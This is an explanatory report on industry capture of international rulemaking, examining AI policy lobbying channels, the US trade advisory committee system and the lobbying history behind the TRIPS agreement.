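# Industry influence over international AI rules and the record of trade negotiations

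## Who drafts international rules, and what industry capture means

Governments negotiate international rules on artificial intelligence (AI), but they seldom work out the details alone. Officials ask companies how the technology works, what a proposed rule would cost and what wording they could accept, and the companies they ask are often the ones the rule would bind. When does that help become control over what the rules say, and how could outsiders tell?

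Trade negotiations offer the longest record on both questions. The United States gives some company and trade-association representatives security clearance to read and comment on negotiating proposals that the public cannot see. Trade agreements now also contain articles on data, software source code and online platforms, so they already include rules that affect AI. This record is relevant to any future agreement between states to limit severe risks from advanced AI.

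### How a treaty text takes shape

Before a government negotiates a treaty, a lead ministry or agency works out a national position that sets out what the government wants, what it would accept and what it will refuse. The lead body consults other ministries, sometimes the legislature, and usually the businesses with a stake. Officials then turn the position into a proposal, written as draft articles in legal language. They often start from an article in an earlier agreement because their own government has already approved the wording.

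Each government then puts forward its draft, and the negotiators merge the drafts into one document, with square brackets around any words still in dispute. They remove the brackets over several rounds as they reach agreement. Ministers usually settle the last few disputes as a package, giving up a phrase in one chapter for a tariff cut or a longer deadline in another. Lawyers check the result for consistency, and the governments sign. Most major treaties become binding on a state only after ratification, the formal consent it gives after whatever approval its constitution requires, often a vote in the legislature.

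An outsider can change the wording at each of these points, but it gets harder at each stage. While officials are still forming the national position, a persuasive memo may be enough, since the government has not yet made any commitments. Once governments have exchanged text, the outsider needs to know what the draft says, and must persuade its own government to reopen a point and the other governments to agree. After signature, the choice is mostly to accept or reject the whole agreement, though some treaties let a state enter a reservation, a declaration that it will not apply a given provision, and legislatures occasionally withhold their vote until governments amend the deal. Non-binding declarations, the form most joint statements on AI safety have taken, are not ratified, so they lack that late check.

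The argument that early contact matters most is stronger than the evidence for it. *How to be heard as a small fish in a big pond* (Stockholm Resilience Centre, 2016) advises groups that lobby the United Nations Environment Programme to get involved early, when they have the most influence. A think-tank executive interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said the stage before a draft of AI legislation exists may be the most important, because it determines the shape of the eventual law. Neither source examined treaty drafting as such, so for treaties this remains a plausible inference.

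### Information, access, influence and capture

Suppose a draft article would require developers to let regulators inspect a model before release. A company might explain to negotiators how such inspections work. This is information, and officials can collect it without showing the company the draft. Access means that the company reads the draft or attends officials' discussions of it. Influence means that the company's actions change the article. Capture is a much stronger charge. It means that industry has lastingly and deliberately shifted the rules, or the people who make them, away from the public interest and towards its own.

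People often confuse access, influence and capture, and most weak arguments about industry power make this mistake. A company can read a draft and object to half of it without changing anything, which is access without influence. It can also improve a clause that would have failed in practice, which is influence but not capture.

Interest groups tend to get access to officials in exchange for information. *NGO Influence in International Organizations* (Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues, 2015) describes how this works. The groups know more than officials about what a decision will do and how the people affected will react. Both sides understand that the groups will slant what they supply. Officials try to screen for this, but screening out all the bias would take too many resources, so they accept some of it, and this changes their decisions.

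Tallberg and colleagues studied influence among 423 organisations active around the United Nations, its environment programme and three regional bodies. They counted business associations as non-governmental organisations. Supplying information and having access were associated with greater influence at the two UN bodies, and partly at the regional ones. Evidence that material resources, alliances or publicity campaigns mattered was mixed or absent. An obvious weakness is that each organisation rated its own influence from 1 to 10. The researchers found no sign that business groups understated their influence, but self-ratings cannot identify which words in a text changed.

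In *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, Betsill and Corell (2001) say a group has influence when it deliberately passes on information that changes negotiators' behaviour. Tallberg and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires an outcome that would not have happened without the group. They also warn against inferring influence from outcomes. A group may get what it wanted without doing anything, or because somebody else pushed for the same thing, while a group that seems to have gained nothing may have blocked an opponent's proposal.

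### What counts as capture

The modern idea of industry capture goes back to 1971, when the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He argued that firms want four things from the state: subsidies, barriers against new rivals, curbs on substitute products and help in fixing prices. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though the article became associated with it.

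One of Stigler's tests concerned the truck weight limits that every American state had by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. Stigler found looser limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where rail hauls were long, which made trucks less of a threat to the railroads. The three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. These correlations are weaker evidence than the wording of two state rules. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of payload if it served one railroad station but only 7,000 if it served two or more, and so competed with the railroad, a difference that is hard to explain by road safety.

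Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that scholars after Stigler have found capture far too easily. Stigler told researchers to deduce a rule's purpose from its winners and losers. But every rule moves money around, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. They define capture as the process, or its result, by which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To show it, a researcher needs:

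- an account of the public interest specific enough that a critic could prove it wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

A motive or a boast is not enough to prove capture. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that the commission would come to "take the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but for Carpenter and Moss it shows only what one interested observer expected. Their nearest example of a fully documented case is the old Civil Aeronautics Board, which according to Stigler had not let in a new trunk airline since 1938. Even that case lacks enough proof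 of what the airlines did. They concede that such a high standard of proof may miss real cases. The problem is probably worse for treaties, since governments keep confidential much of the material that would show who did what.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces a rule's benefit, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one. Capture can loosen rules as well as tighten them. Stigler described incumbents demanding rules to keep rivals out, while Carpenter and Moss use "corrosive capture" for cases where firms get regulation weakened or left unenforced.

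Capture is hard to establish because people disagree about what serves the public interest. Engstrom (2013), who calls for more rigour in using the term, observes that nobody can allege capture without a view of what the policy should have been. Interested parties tend to hold views that suit them. *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application* (2022) compares how interest groups judged 41 rules and guidance documents of the US Food and Drug Administration. Groups that took part in the same rulemaking disagreed on whether industry had captured it, even when given the same definition. Its author attributes this to losers alleging capture more readily than winners.

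In an essay for the online publication ProMarket, Carpenter proposes a partial solution: measuring agencies against the statutes that legislatures have passed. A treaty under negotiation has no such statute. The nearest substitutes are the objectives a legislature has set for its negotiators and the domestic laws the treaty would override.

### Testing a treaty text for influence

Judging whether industry captured a negotiated text requires comparing what industry asked for with the text before and after the request, and checking whether another explanation fits equally well.

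Evidence of industry influence depends largely on dates. If a trade association submits a sentence in March, no government has proposed it, and the same sentence appears in the April draft, influence is the most likely explanation. If the sentence was already in the government's February draft, the March letter shows only agreement. The other explanations are usually mundane. Officials may have wanted the clause anyway, another government may have insisted on it, or negotiators may have copied it from an older agreement, which raises the question of who wrote that one. Negotiators may also have kept the clause in exchange for a concession on an unrelated issue.

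Secrecy makes these tests hard to apply in practice, because researchers often have only the final text and rely on leaks or documents released under freedom-of-information laws for earlier drafts. A case that passes all three tests establishes influence. Capture also requires harm to some defensible account of the public interest and a pattern that goes beyond one clause.

### How companies reach AI policy-makers

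Wei, then a fellow at the research organisation RAND, and colleagues drew up an early list of the channels through which industry influences AI policy. In January and February 2024 they interviewed 17 experts, mostly American: current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Each expert picked from a table of possible mechanisms the ones they thought mattered in AI policy.

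| Channel | What companies do | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby through meetings, dinners, events and trade associations | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund laboratories and posts, and supply computing power that researchers lack | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts about their systems, or release the flattering ones | 9 |
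| Status | Use technical prestige and social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Pay for sponsored content and co-host media events | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, or intangibles such as speaking slots | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Slow down bodies that write standards | 1 |
| Information overload | Send officials more than they can assess | 1 |

Several of these details would also apply to a treaty negotiation. One expert called perceived industry consensus by far the biggest channel of influence, since governments tend to defer to it, and a trade association can make a position written by its larger members look like a consensus. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", where officials have to argue on the companies' terms. *Regulatory capture's third face of power* (Li, 2023) describes a subtler form of influence in digital trade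 agreements, in which lobbyists and officials come to share assumptions about what the public interest is.

Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured US AI policy. They worried about weak regulation or none, the outcome associated with corrosive capture. Only three mentioned firms using rules to hold back competitors, and one of those said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that technology firms have been remarkably unlikely to lobby for protection against rivals, and adds that many other special interests could sway a central AI regulator. This is a fair reply to Stigler, but it does little to address the worry about rules that are too weak.

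The table counts the experts who named each channel, but it doesn't measure how much effect any channel had. The sample was small and not random. It covered US policy, and Wei and colleagues caution that capture in international institutions may look very different.

Later work has added more examples than proof. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 articles published around the final EU AI Act talks and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. The most common involved narratives, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and the evasion or contentious reading of existing law. The study is a useful catalogue of tactics, and it covers international meetings, which Wei and colleagues did not. But these instances are reported attempts or circumstances. By the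 tests above, most would be evidence of what industry wanted, but not of whether any text changed.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined the citations in 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal AI proposals and requests for information. If companies were swamping regulators with technical material, it should have shown up there. After controlling for comment length, they found that business commenters supplied less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. They conclude that comments alone give little support to the idea that industry captures regulators through the information it provides.

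Public comments are the channel everyone can see, and a company that can call an official has less need to back a written submission with citations. Tran and colleagues also report Love's finding that, in 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text, so these citations should be treated with care as evidence of influence.

### Why governments consult industry anyway

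The case for involving companies is strong, starting with their technical knowledge. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) cites figures showing that industry produced all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models released in 2022. Negotiators, by contrast, are mostly diplomats and lawyers. Tallberg and colleagues argue that international bodies can rarely match even the expertise of national administrations, and that outside groups supply for free what would otherwise need a research budget. Wei and colleagues are concerned about capture, but they regard some industry participation as both inevitable and desirable.

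Drafters who lack technical knowledge can write rules that fail. For example, a draft treaty article might require developers to withdraw a dangerous model from use. This works if the model runs only on the developer's own servers. But if the developer has published the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, copies sit on thousands of machines and nobody can recall them. An engineer would spot the problem in minutes, but a treaty that no engineer had seen might go into force with the flaw in it. Companies also have reason to prevent this, since badly designed regulation is bad for business.

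The same engineer's employer may also propose the fix, which may be to exempt every model with published weights. In interviews by Wei and colleagues, one expert described similar industry efforts to widen the open-source exemption in the EU AI Act. Officials cannot easily separate the sound parts of such advice from the self-serving parts. A former congressional staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked against cybercrime. The staffer said they gave Congress helpful information mixed with things that suited the company.

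## The US system of cleared trade advisors

American trade officials deal with this mixture of expertise and self-interest under Section 135 of the Trade Act of 1974. It requires the President to seek private-sector advice on trade negotiations, and provides for committees whose members learn the government's plans in confidence. The members are called cleared advisors because they must first pass a background check. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), the White House agency that leads trade negotiations, manages the committees with the Commerce, Agriculture and Labor departments.

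Congress wanted commercial interests represented in trade negotiations. In the early 1960s, some members reportedly worried that diplomats were putting foreign policy ahead of trade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of the U.S. Trade Representative* (2026). Congress took most trade negotiations away from the State Department in 1962 and added the advisory committees in 1974.

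### From appointment to final report

Section 135 creates a hierarchy of committees, with the Advisory Committee for Trade Policy and Negotiations (ACTPN) at the top. The President appoints its members (up to 45) on USTR's recommendation. The law reserves places for labour, industry, agriculture, small business, services, retailers, state or local governments, environmental groups and consumer interests. Policy committees below ACTPN cover subjects such as labour, the environment, agriculture and Africa.

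The most specialised committees each cover a sector or a technical subject. Fifteen of them are Industry Trade Advisory Committees (ITACs). USTR and the Secretary of Commerce jointly appoint ITAC members. Other committees cover farm goods such as grains or fruit and vegetables.

The President must, as far as feasible, collect advice on negotiating objectives before talks begin. During talks, USTR must tell the committees about significant developments and the overall objectives and positions of the United States and the other parties. Section 135 does not mention draft articles, and whether advisors read the negotiating text depends on confidentiality rules that USTR and the departments write.

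In practice, advisors have read the draft. *Business Interests Dominate U.S. Trade Advisory System* (2023), a press release from the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate power, describes advisors opening US proposals on a website and commenting on them to get changes. USTR may ignore the comments, but it must tell a committee when it departs significantly from that committee's advice. The law gives the public no similar right to an explanation. Outside groups can send USTR their views informally, but they can't see the draft.

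The head of a US delegation may also let advisors attend international meetings, but they may not speak or negotiate for the United States.

When negotiations end, each affected committee must report on the agreement to the President, Congress and USTR within 30 days after the President notifies Congress of an intention to enter into it. ACTPN and the policy committees give an opinion on whether the agreement promotes the country's economic interests and meets the objectives Congress set. An ITAC has to assess only whether the agreement provides "equity and reciprocity" within its own sector, and need not consider people outside it. These reports are still among the few public records of what advisors wanted. The committee for digital trade wrote them on both the Trans-Pacific Partnership and the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement.

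The reporting duty covers only agreements that a President concludes under Trade Promotion Authority, the procedure by which Congress agrees to vote on a trade deal without amending it. That authority lapsed in 2021. Since then, both the Biden and the second Trump administrations have negotiated executive-led deals. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress generally has no formal role in these deals. Section 135 requires no closing report on them, so they may leave even less of a written record than older agreements.

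### Which open-government duties fall away

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 sets rules for outside groups that advise federal agencies. Section 135 keeps some of these rules for trade committees and suspends others.

| Rule for advisory committees | Position for trade committees |
|---|---|
| The agency files a charter | Applies |
| A federal officer calls and attends every meeting | Applies |
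| Membership is fairly balanced | Applies, but is hard to enforce in court |
| The agency gives public notice of meetings | Does not apply to confidential trade matters |
| The public may attend and take part | Does not apply to confidential trade matters |
| The public may read committee documents | Does not apply to confidential trade matters |
| The committee expires after two years unless renewed | The term may run for four years |

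The exemption applies only when the President or a delegated official determines that a meeting will cover matters whose disclosure would "seriously compromise" the development of trade policy, negotiating objectives or bargaining positions. Since the committees exist largely to discuss those subjects, the condition is probably easy to meet.

Confidentiality covers the advice as well as the drafts. Advisors sign a non-disclosure agreement, and companies may submit information and recommendations in confidence. Officials can show these submissions only to designated colleagues, certain members and staff of Congress and, for some material, the advisory committees. The government can therefore lawfully withhold both a company's request and the drafts written before and after it. Committee records are in principle open to inspection, subject to exceptions in the Freedom of Information Act and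 the Trade Act.

### The digital economy committee

AI companies have the most obvious interest in ITAC 6, the committee on the digital economy, which covers information and communications technologies, electronic commerce, and digital products and services. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Charter of the Industry Trade Advisory Committee on Digital Economy*, filed on 16 July 2026, the committee gives "detailed policy and technical advice" on trade barriers, the negotiation of agreements, and how existing agreements work. It can set up subcommittees only if Commerce and USTR agree, and these must report to the full committee rather than directly to officials.

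The ITAC charters follow a template. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *ITAC 04 Charter 2026–2030* (2026), the consumer goods committee has up to 50 unpaid members, who elect their own chair. A federal officer calls or approves each meeting, approves the agenda, stays for the whole session and may end it. Commerce estimates the annual cost at $54,205, of which about $50,000 pays for roughly a third of one official's working year. That excludes negotiators' time, but it is still a small staff for a committee whose members' employers have their own lobbying departments.

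The budget also includes ten background checks at $370.50 each. Members must qualify for "moderate risk public trust", a level the government uses for sensitive work that does not involve classified information. Critics call the advisors' status a "security clearance", which suggests a stricter check than the 2026 charter requires.

Each member represents a company or organisation, so is not a special government employee. That term covers outsiders who work for the government part-time, usually because of their personal expertise, and who take on many of a civil servant's ethics duties. USTR's *Notice of Continuation and Request for Nominations for the Advisory Committee* (2026) states that special government employees on ACTPN are subject to conflict-of-interest rules and may have to file a financial disclosure report. Federal criminal law also bars them from taking part in particular matters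 that affect their own finances, unless they have an exemption or waiver.

These rules do not apply to ITAC members. A vice-president of a cloud-computing company can advise on a data-flow article that would save the company money, and need not disclose any shares in the company. Registered lobbyists can also hold representative seats. ACTPN excludes them only from its few seats for individual experts, and the eligibility rules for the ITACs, where every seat is a representative one, do not exclude them.

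There is a sensible reason for the distinction, since a representative's bias is public knowledge and speaking for an employer is the job. It would be odd to appoint someone to state Amazon's view and then disqualify that person for having a stake in Amazon. But this reasoning depends on someone else representing the people who would lose from Amazon's proposal. Where nobody does, the government has removed the ethics rules without adding another safeguard.

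### Who may apply, and who got in

In March 2026 Commerce and USTR invited applications for the 2026–2030 term. USTR (2026) set out the conditions for the ITACs. An applicant must be a US citizen who does not work full-time for a government and is not a registered agent of a foreign interest. The sponsoring company must be American-controlled and must trade internationally or directly support companies that do. Sponsors with 10 percent or more foreign ownership, funding or membership must show that it does not amount to control. ITACs meet about six times a year on average.

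Trade unions and non-governmental organisations may also sponsor applicants. But if neither a group nor its members trade internationally, it qualifies only when Commerce and USTR decide that a committee needs members with a "demonstrated interest" in trade. Consumer and AI safety groups would normally depend on this decision.

The selection factors can conflict. Officials are supposed to balance each committee by industry subsector, point of view, geography and size of organisation, but they also consider an applicant's ability to contribute to the "America First Trade Policy". A consumer advocate who opposes that policy would widen the committee's range of views but rate poorly on ability to contribute to the policy.

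The new terms have begun. MarineLink's *Wing Group CEO Andrew Branagh Joins U.S. Department of Commerce Trade Advisory* (2026) reported Branagh's appointment to the small business committee, effective 16 July, the day Commerce filed the ITAC 6 charter.

Rethink Trade, a programme of the American Economic Liberties Project, produced the best-known count of advisors in March 2023, during the previous presidential term. It mapped the names and employers of everyone on the government's 27 trade advisory committees, then sorted each person into one of 23 economic sectors, based on their organisation's main activity, and one of 13 types of organisation. It found 479 individual advisors, of whom 401, or 84 percent, represented business. Of the 16 advisors associated with the technology sector, 14 represented corporate interests, with Amazon, Google, Oracle and Qualcomm among the employers. None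 of the 16 came from a consumer, civil rights or union background.

Rethink Trade campaigns for a different system, so its categories need checking. Its "business" category includes small firms, agricultural promotion boards and professional associations, but large corporations and corporate trade associations alone still made up 69 percent of advisors. Agriculture and food accounted for 40 percent of all advisors, so much of the headline figure reflects farm committees that have little to do with digital rules. The release also seems to overstate its case in describing 25 of the 26 committees other than ACTPN as predominantly or entirely business, since it puts the corporate share of the environment committee at only 40 percent. The method is simple, and anyone with the membership lists could repeat it.

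Other figures for the system's size differ. Agri-Pulse's *USTR's weekly trade calls keeping farm sector updated on progress*, from May 2025, cites USTR's website for a total of more than 700 cleared advisors on 26 committees. The International Trade Administration's *Industry Trade Advisory Center* mentions over 300 industry executives on the ITACs alone. Appointment rounds can change the numbers quickly. In USDA (2023), the Agriculture Department announced 130 new members for seven farm committees, five months after Rethink Trade published its count.

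Independent bodies have mostly studied questions other than whether the system favours business. *International Trade*, 2009 testimony by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, drew on a 2002 survey of 720 of the system's 735 members about their experience of it. GAO had recommended changes to how agencies consulted the committees, to logistics and to the system's structure, and the testimony reviewed what agencies had changed since. It is much better evidence on how the system runs than on its balance. In 2026 the Congressional Research Service described the dispute over balance but made no count of its own. None of these counts shows whether the advisors changed any text.

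### Advisors, Congress and the public

In 2023 advisors could read draft trade texts more easily than the legislators who would have to vote on trade agreements, and the public could not see the drafts at all. Rethink Trade pointed out that advisors could log in to a website, while members of Congress had to travel to a secure room. In USTR emails from January 2023 about the Taiwan talks, an aide to Senator Elizabeth Warren also mentioned "a bit of a lag" between delivery of a text and Senate Security working out who could see it.

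Congress reversed the order for one negotiation. A 2023 law requires USTR, in any further talks under the US–Taiwan trade agreement, to show its texts to Congress before it shows them to Taiwan or anyone else outside the executive branch, including advisors. Congress could write this simple fix into any future negotiating mandate.

Both groups have had less access to the text of recent deals. Spiegelman (2025) reported in *Finance Committee lacks key information on trade talks, staffer says* that, according to a Senate Finance Committee staffer, USTR had classified the list of countries it was negotiating with and had refused repeated requests for negotiating texts. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, has defended the administration by pointing to its consultations with congressional offices.

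In 2025, USTR began briefing the advisors in weekly calls, one of which drew more than 175 participants. Industry sources told Agri-Pulse that this was a clear improvement on the Biden years, when officials often cancelled similar calls or had little to say. But the advisors did not know the final terms of the US–UK deal before it was announced, and at least one industry representative was surprised that it left out a sector that conversations with officials had suggested would be included. European Union officials told reporters they had a fairly clear idea of what Washington wanted from them, while American industry sources said USTR had not shared those demands with industry.

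The influence of a committee seat depends on the administration, which decides how much of the text advisors see and how seriously to take their comments. A company with a friend in the White House may do better than one with an ITAC member. The critics' description of advisors reading every draft fits the 2023 talks better than the 2025 tariff deals.

### Attempts to change the balance

Opponents of the system first challenged it in court under the rule that advisory committees must be fairly balanced. In 1999 a federal judge in Seattle sided with conservation groups and ordered the government to appoint an environmental representative to the committees on lumber and paper. But in 2008 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a similar claim by public health groups, in *Center for Policy Analysis on Trade and Health v. Office of the United States Trade Representative*. The judges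 reasoned that the law gave them no meaningful standard for deciding what a fair balance on these committees would be. Officials must still follow the rule, but the decision made it hard for outsiders to enforce.

Labour and environmental groups have their own committees. The Labor Advisory Committee is the only committee without a corporate representative, because all its members come from organised labour. It can comment on a whole agreement, but this is a poor substitute for a seat on the ITAC that reviews the digital articles line by line.

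Membership of the Trade and Environment Policy Advisory Committee can shift quickly. In its call for members, USTR (2023) listed environmental interest groups, including environmental justice groups, alongside industry, academics and consumer groups. USTR renewed the committee's charter in 2026, and *Climate voices join federal trade advisory panel* (Siegel, 2026) reported that the new members included right-leaning climate advocates who favour fees on polluting imports.

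USTR's *Trade and Environment Policy Advisory Committee (TEPAC)* lists 16 members for the 2026–2030 term. Nine represent companies or trade associations, including Amazon Web Services, the American Petroleum Institute and Bechtel. Five come from policy organisations and two from animal welfare groups. No university or consumer group is on the list. Companies and trade associations hold 56 percent of the seats, compared with the 40 percent Rethink Trade found in 2023. Because the committee is small and the classification is rough, only the direction of the change is reliable.

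The most ambitious reform changed the membership of ACTPN. USTR's *Advisory Committee for Trade Policy and Negotiations (ACTPN)*, a membership list archived in 2013, included the National Pork Producers Council, the Grocery Manufacturers Association, FedEx Express and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, along with the governor of New Jersey. In March 2023 President Biden appointed 14 members, including Elizabeth Shuler of the labour federation AFL-CIO, Sean O'Brien of the Teamsters union and Manish Bapna of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. In USTR's *Statement by Ambassador Katherine Tai Following President Biden’s Appointment of Members* (2023), Tai, then the Trade Representative, linked the appointments to a "worker-centered trade agenda". According to Rethink Trade, corporate representatives were in a minority for the first time in almost 50 years.

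The change affected only the one committee that USTR controlled alone. In August 2023 Senator Warren and Representative Pramila Jayapal asked the administration to rebalance the rest. Their letter said that "corporate lobbyists" held roughly 80 percent of ITAC seats (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2023), though the term is loose, since many of these members are executives. Commerce and USTR kept the ITACs they had appointed in 2022.

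Even on ACTPN, the reform was temporary. In October 2024 Biden added four members to the existing 22: the president of the United Steelworkers, an ice-cream entrepreneur, a venture capitalist and a partner in a law firm. In March 2026 USTR sought nominations for a new four-year charter and asked applicants to show how they would contribute to "America First trade policies". ACTPN members serve at the President's discretion and their terms cannot outlast the charter, so the renewal let President Trump choose every member.

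The statute requires the committee to include representatives of environmental and conservation organisations and of consumer interests. The 2026 notice replaced the environmental and conservation organisations with "nongovernmental organizations" and left out consumer interests. A notice cannot repeal a statute, but after the 2008 ruling it is unclear who could successfully sue over a missing consumer representative.

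### The defence of business seats

Officials defend the committees mainly as a source of bargaining strength. The International Trade Administration, the Commerce agency that manages the ITACs, argues that advisors identify foreign barriers and help set objectives, so that the United States can show "a united front" to other governments. USTR says section 135 is meant to ensure that trade policy adequately reflects US commercial and economic interests. On that reading, Congress intended a business majority.

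Business groups put more weight on what advisors know. John Murphy, who directs trade advocacy at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argues in *The Voice of Business* that good trade policy requires "seeking and heeding" the advice of people who make, grow and sell things across borders. Officials need this knowledge, and advisors can catch drafting errors only if they see the text.

The expertise argument supports letting some industry people read drafts, but it does not show why they should hold four-fifths of the seats. Unions know how a rule affects working conditions, and a university computer scientist may understand source code as well as a software company's lawyer. The US also does not present a very united front if the unions and consumer groups that oppose a clause learn of it only once the text is final.

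Secrecy needs a separate justification, which depends on the document. Publishing an internal paper on the government's fallback position would give the other side an advantage. That reason doesn't apply to a proposal negotiators have already handed over, because the other government has read it. Keeping that text from the public may still help, since it lets officials compromise without a fight at home over each draft and keeps third countries from studying it. But it mostly keeps the text from American voters, while the government has shared such texts with hundreds of private advisors.

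The 2023 ACTPN appointments show that rebalancing need not shut business out. The White House's *President Biden Announces Key Appointments to Boards and Commissions* (2023) lists Revathi Advaithi, chief executive of the electronics manufacturer Flex, first among the new members, and also includes Wendell Weeks, head of the glassmaker Corning. Business remained represented on the committee without holding most of the seats, and the change did not need a new law.

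## TRIPS and ACTA, two intellectual property treaties

In the 1980s a few chief executives used the American advisory system to promote an international agreement on intellectual property, the exclusive rights that patents, copyright and trademarks give their owners. The result was the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which governments signed in 1994 as part of the package that created the World Trade Organization (WTO). Companies got most of what they wanted from it. About fifteen years later, USTR let selected companies read a secret draft of the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA). The European Parliament rejected ACTA in 2012, only Japan ratified it, and it has never taken effect.

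### What TRIPS changed

Before TRIPS, governments were largely free to decide what to protect. The Paris Convention of 1883, the main patent treaty, required members to treat foreign inventors like their own citizens, but let them choose what could be patented and for how long. Many did not allow patents on medicines, to keep them cheap. *Who Owns the Knowledge Economy?* (Drahos and Braithwaite, 2004) cites a 1988 survey in which 49 of the convention's 98 members excluded pharmaceutical products from patent protection and 32 excluded computer programs.

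TRIPS set minimum standards for every WTO member. Governments must grant 20-year patents in nearly every field of technology, including medicines, and protect software by copyright. A member that breaks the rules can face trade sanctions. Developing countries had little to gain directly, since their citizens held only about 1 percent of the world's patents in the 1970s. Sell (2003) points out in *Private Power, Public Law* that the industrialised countries had built much of their strength by copying others' inventions, which TRIPS largely prevented later comers from doing.

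### How the companies won over Europe and Japan

The campaign worked through the top committee of the advisory system, then called the Advisory Committee for Trade Negotiations and chaired by Edmund Pratt, chief executive of the drug company Pfizer. In October 1985 the committee's task force on intellectual property, which included John Opel of IBM, recommended bringing the subject into the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's forerunner.

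Sell (2010), in *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy*, reports that in early 1986 Clayton Yeutter, then the US Trade Representative, told Pratt and Opel that he was convinced, but that his counterparts in Europe, Japan and Canada were not. He asked their companies to arrange for those governments to be lobbied. "They are under no pressure from their industry," he said. "Can you get it?"

That March, Pratt and Opel founded the Intellectual Property Committee, an informal group of American companies that included Pfizer, Merck, IBM, DuPont and General Motors. Accounts differ on whether it had twelve or thirteen members. The companies' chief executives contacted their counterparts abroad directly, and the committee sent delegations to Europe in June and Japan in August.

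Europe was the main target. Officials at the European Commission had already struggled to harmonise intellectual property law within Europe, and wanted the trade talks to deal only with counterfeit goods. UNICE, the European employers' federation, was then commenting on the Commission's negotiating drafts, and in May 1987 it published a paper calling the Commission's approach too narrow. According to Drahos and Braithwaite, the European negotiators adopted the broader position within months.

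This is the best-dated evidence of influence in this history. The Commission changed its view in the direction the business federation, UNICE, wanted after UNICE objected in writing. The change cannot be attributed to UNICE alone, because American officials were pressing for it as well, but the American committee had helped to create that pressure.

### The companies' draft and the final text

On 14 June 1988 the American committee, UNICE and the Japanese business federation Keidanren published the *Basic Framework of GATT Provisions on Intellectual Property*, a document of almost a hundred pages. Because American, European and Japanese law differed too much for detailed legal rules, the drafters set out principles that governments could use to judge any country's laws. Pratt later called it a "multilateral blueprint".

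The table compares the main demands of the companies and the US government with what TRIPS provides, drawing on Drahos and Braithwaite and Sell.

| Issue | What the companies or US negotiators wanted | What TRIPS provides |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | No exclusions by subject matter | Nearly all fields, but states may exclude plants and animals |
| Software | Copyright protection | Copyright protection |
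| Enforcement | Effective procedures and criminal penalties | Civil and criminal penalties, with trade sanctions through the WTO |
| Compulsory licences, which let others use a patent without the owner's consent | Tighter limits | States can still grant them |
| Parallel imports, genuine goods bought where they are cheaper | A ban | No ban |
| Membership | At first, only governments that chose to join | Every WTO member |

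The companies got broader membership than they had asked for. Their 1988 strategy assumed that interested governments would adopt a code first and give others incentives to join later. Sell concludes that they got "most of what they wanted", and the sponsors were surprised by how much they got.

The resemblance between the two texts does not show that negotiators copied the companies' draft. The United States and Switzerland submitted proposals in October 1987, and Japan and the European Community followed in November, all more than six months before the *Basic Framework* appeared. The companies had also based their principles on existing laws in industrialised countries, so negotiators could have taken the same ideas from those laws. Pratt also had reason to exaggerate his part.

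But the companies had been advising USTR since well before October 1987. Pratt recalled that once intellectual property was on the GATT agenda, the government asked the private sector for specific proposals. The companies probably influenced the American position mostly through those earlier contacts, which are harder to trace than a published document. The *Basic Framework* then showed other governments that businesses in all three economies agreed.

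### Textiles, farm goods and the threat of sanctions

Company lobbying does not explain why more than a hundred governments signed TRIPS, which would cost many of them money. The usual explanation is that, in return, other parts of the trade package gave them better access to rich countries' markets for textiles and farm goods.

Carlos Correa, who led the commission in Buenos Aires that instructed Argentina's negotiators, gives a first-hand account in *History of the Negotiations of the TRIPS Agreement* (2025), a brief from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. The 1986 declaration that opened the trade round was ambiguous. Developed countries read it as a mandate for a full agreement on intellectual property, while developing countries insisted for more than two years that it covered only counterfeit goods. At a ministerial meeting in Montreal, developed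 countries told developing countries that there would be no concessions on agriculture or textiles unless the talks also covered intellectual property. In April 1989 ministers agreed to negotiate full standards for intellectual property.

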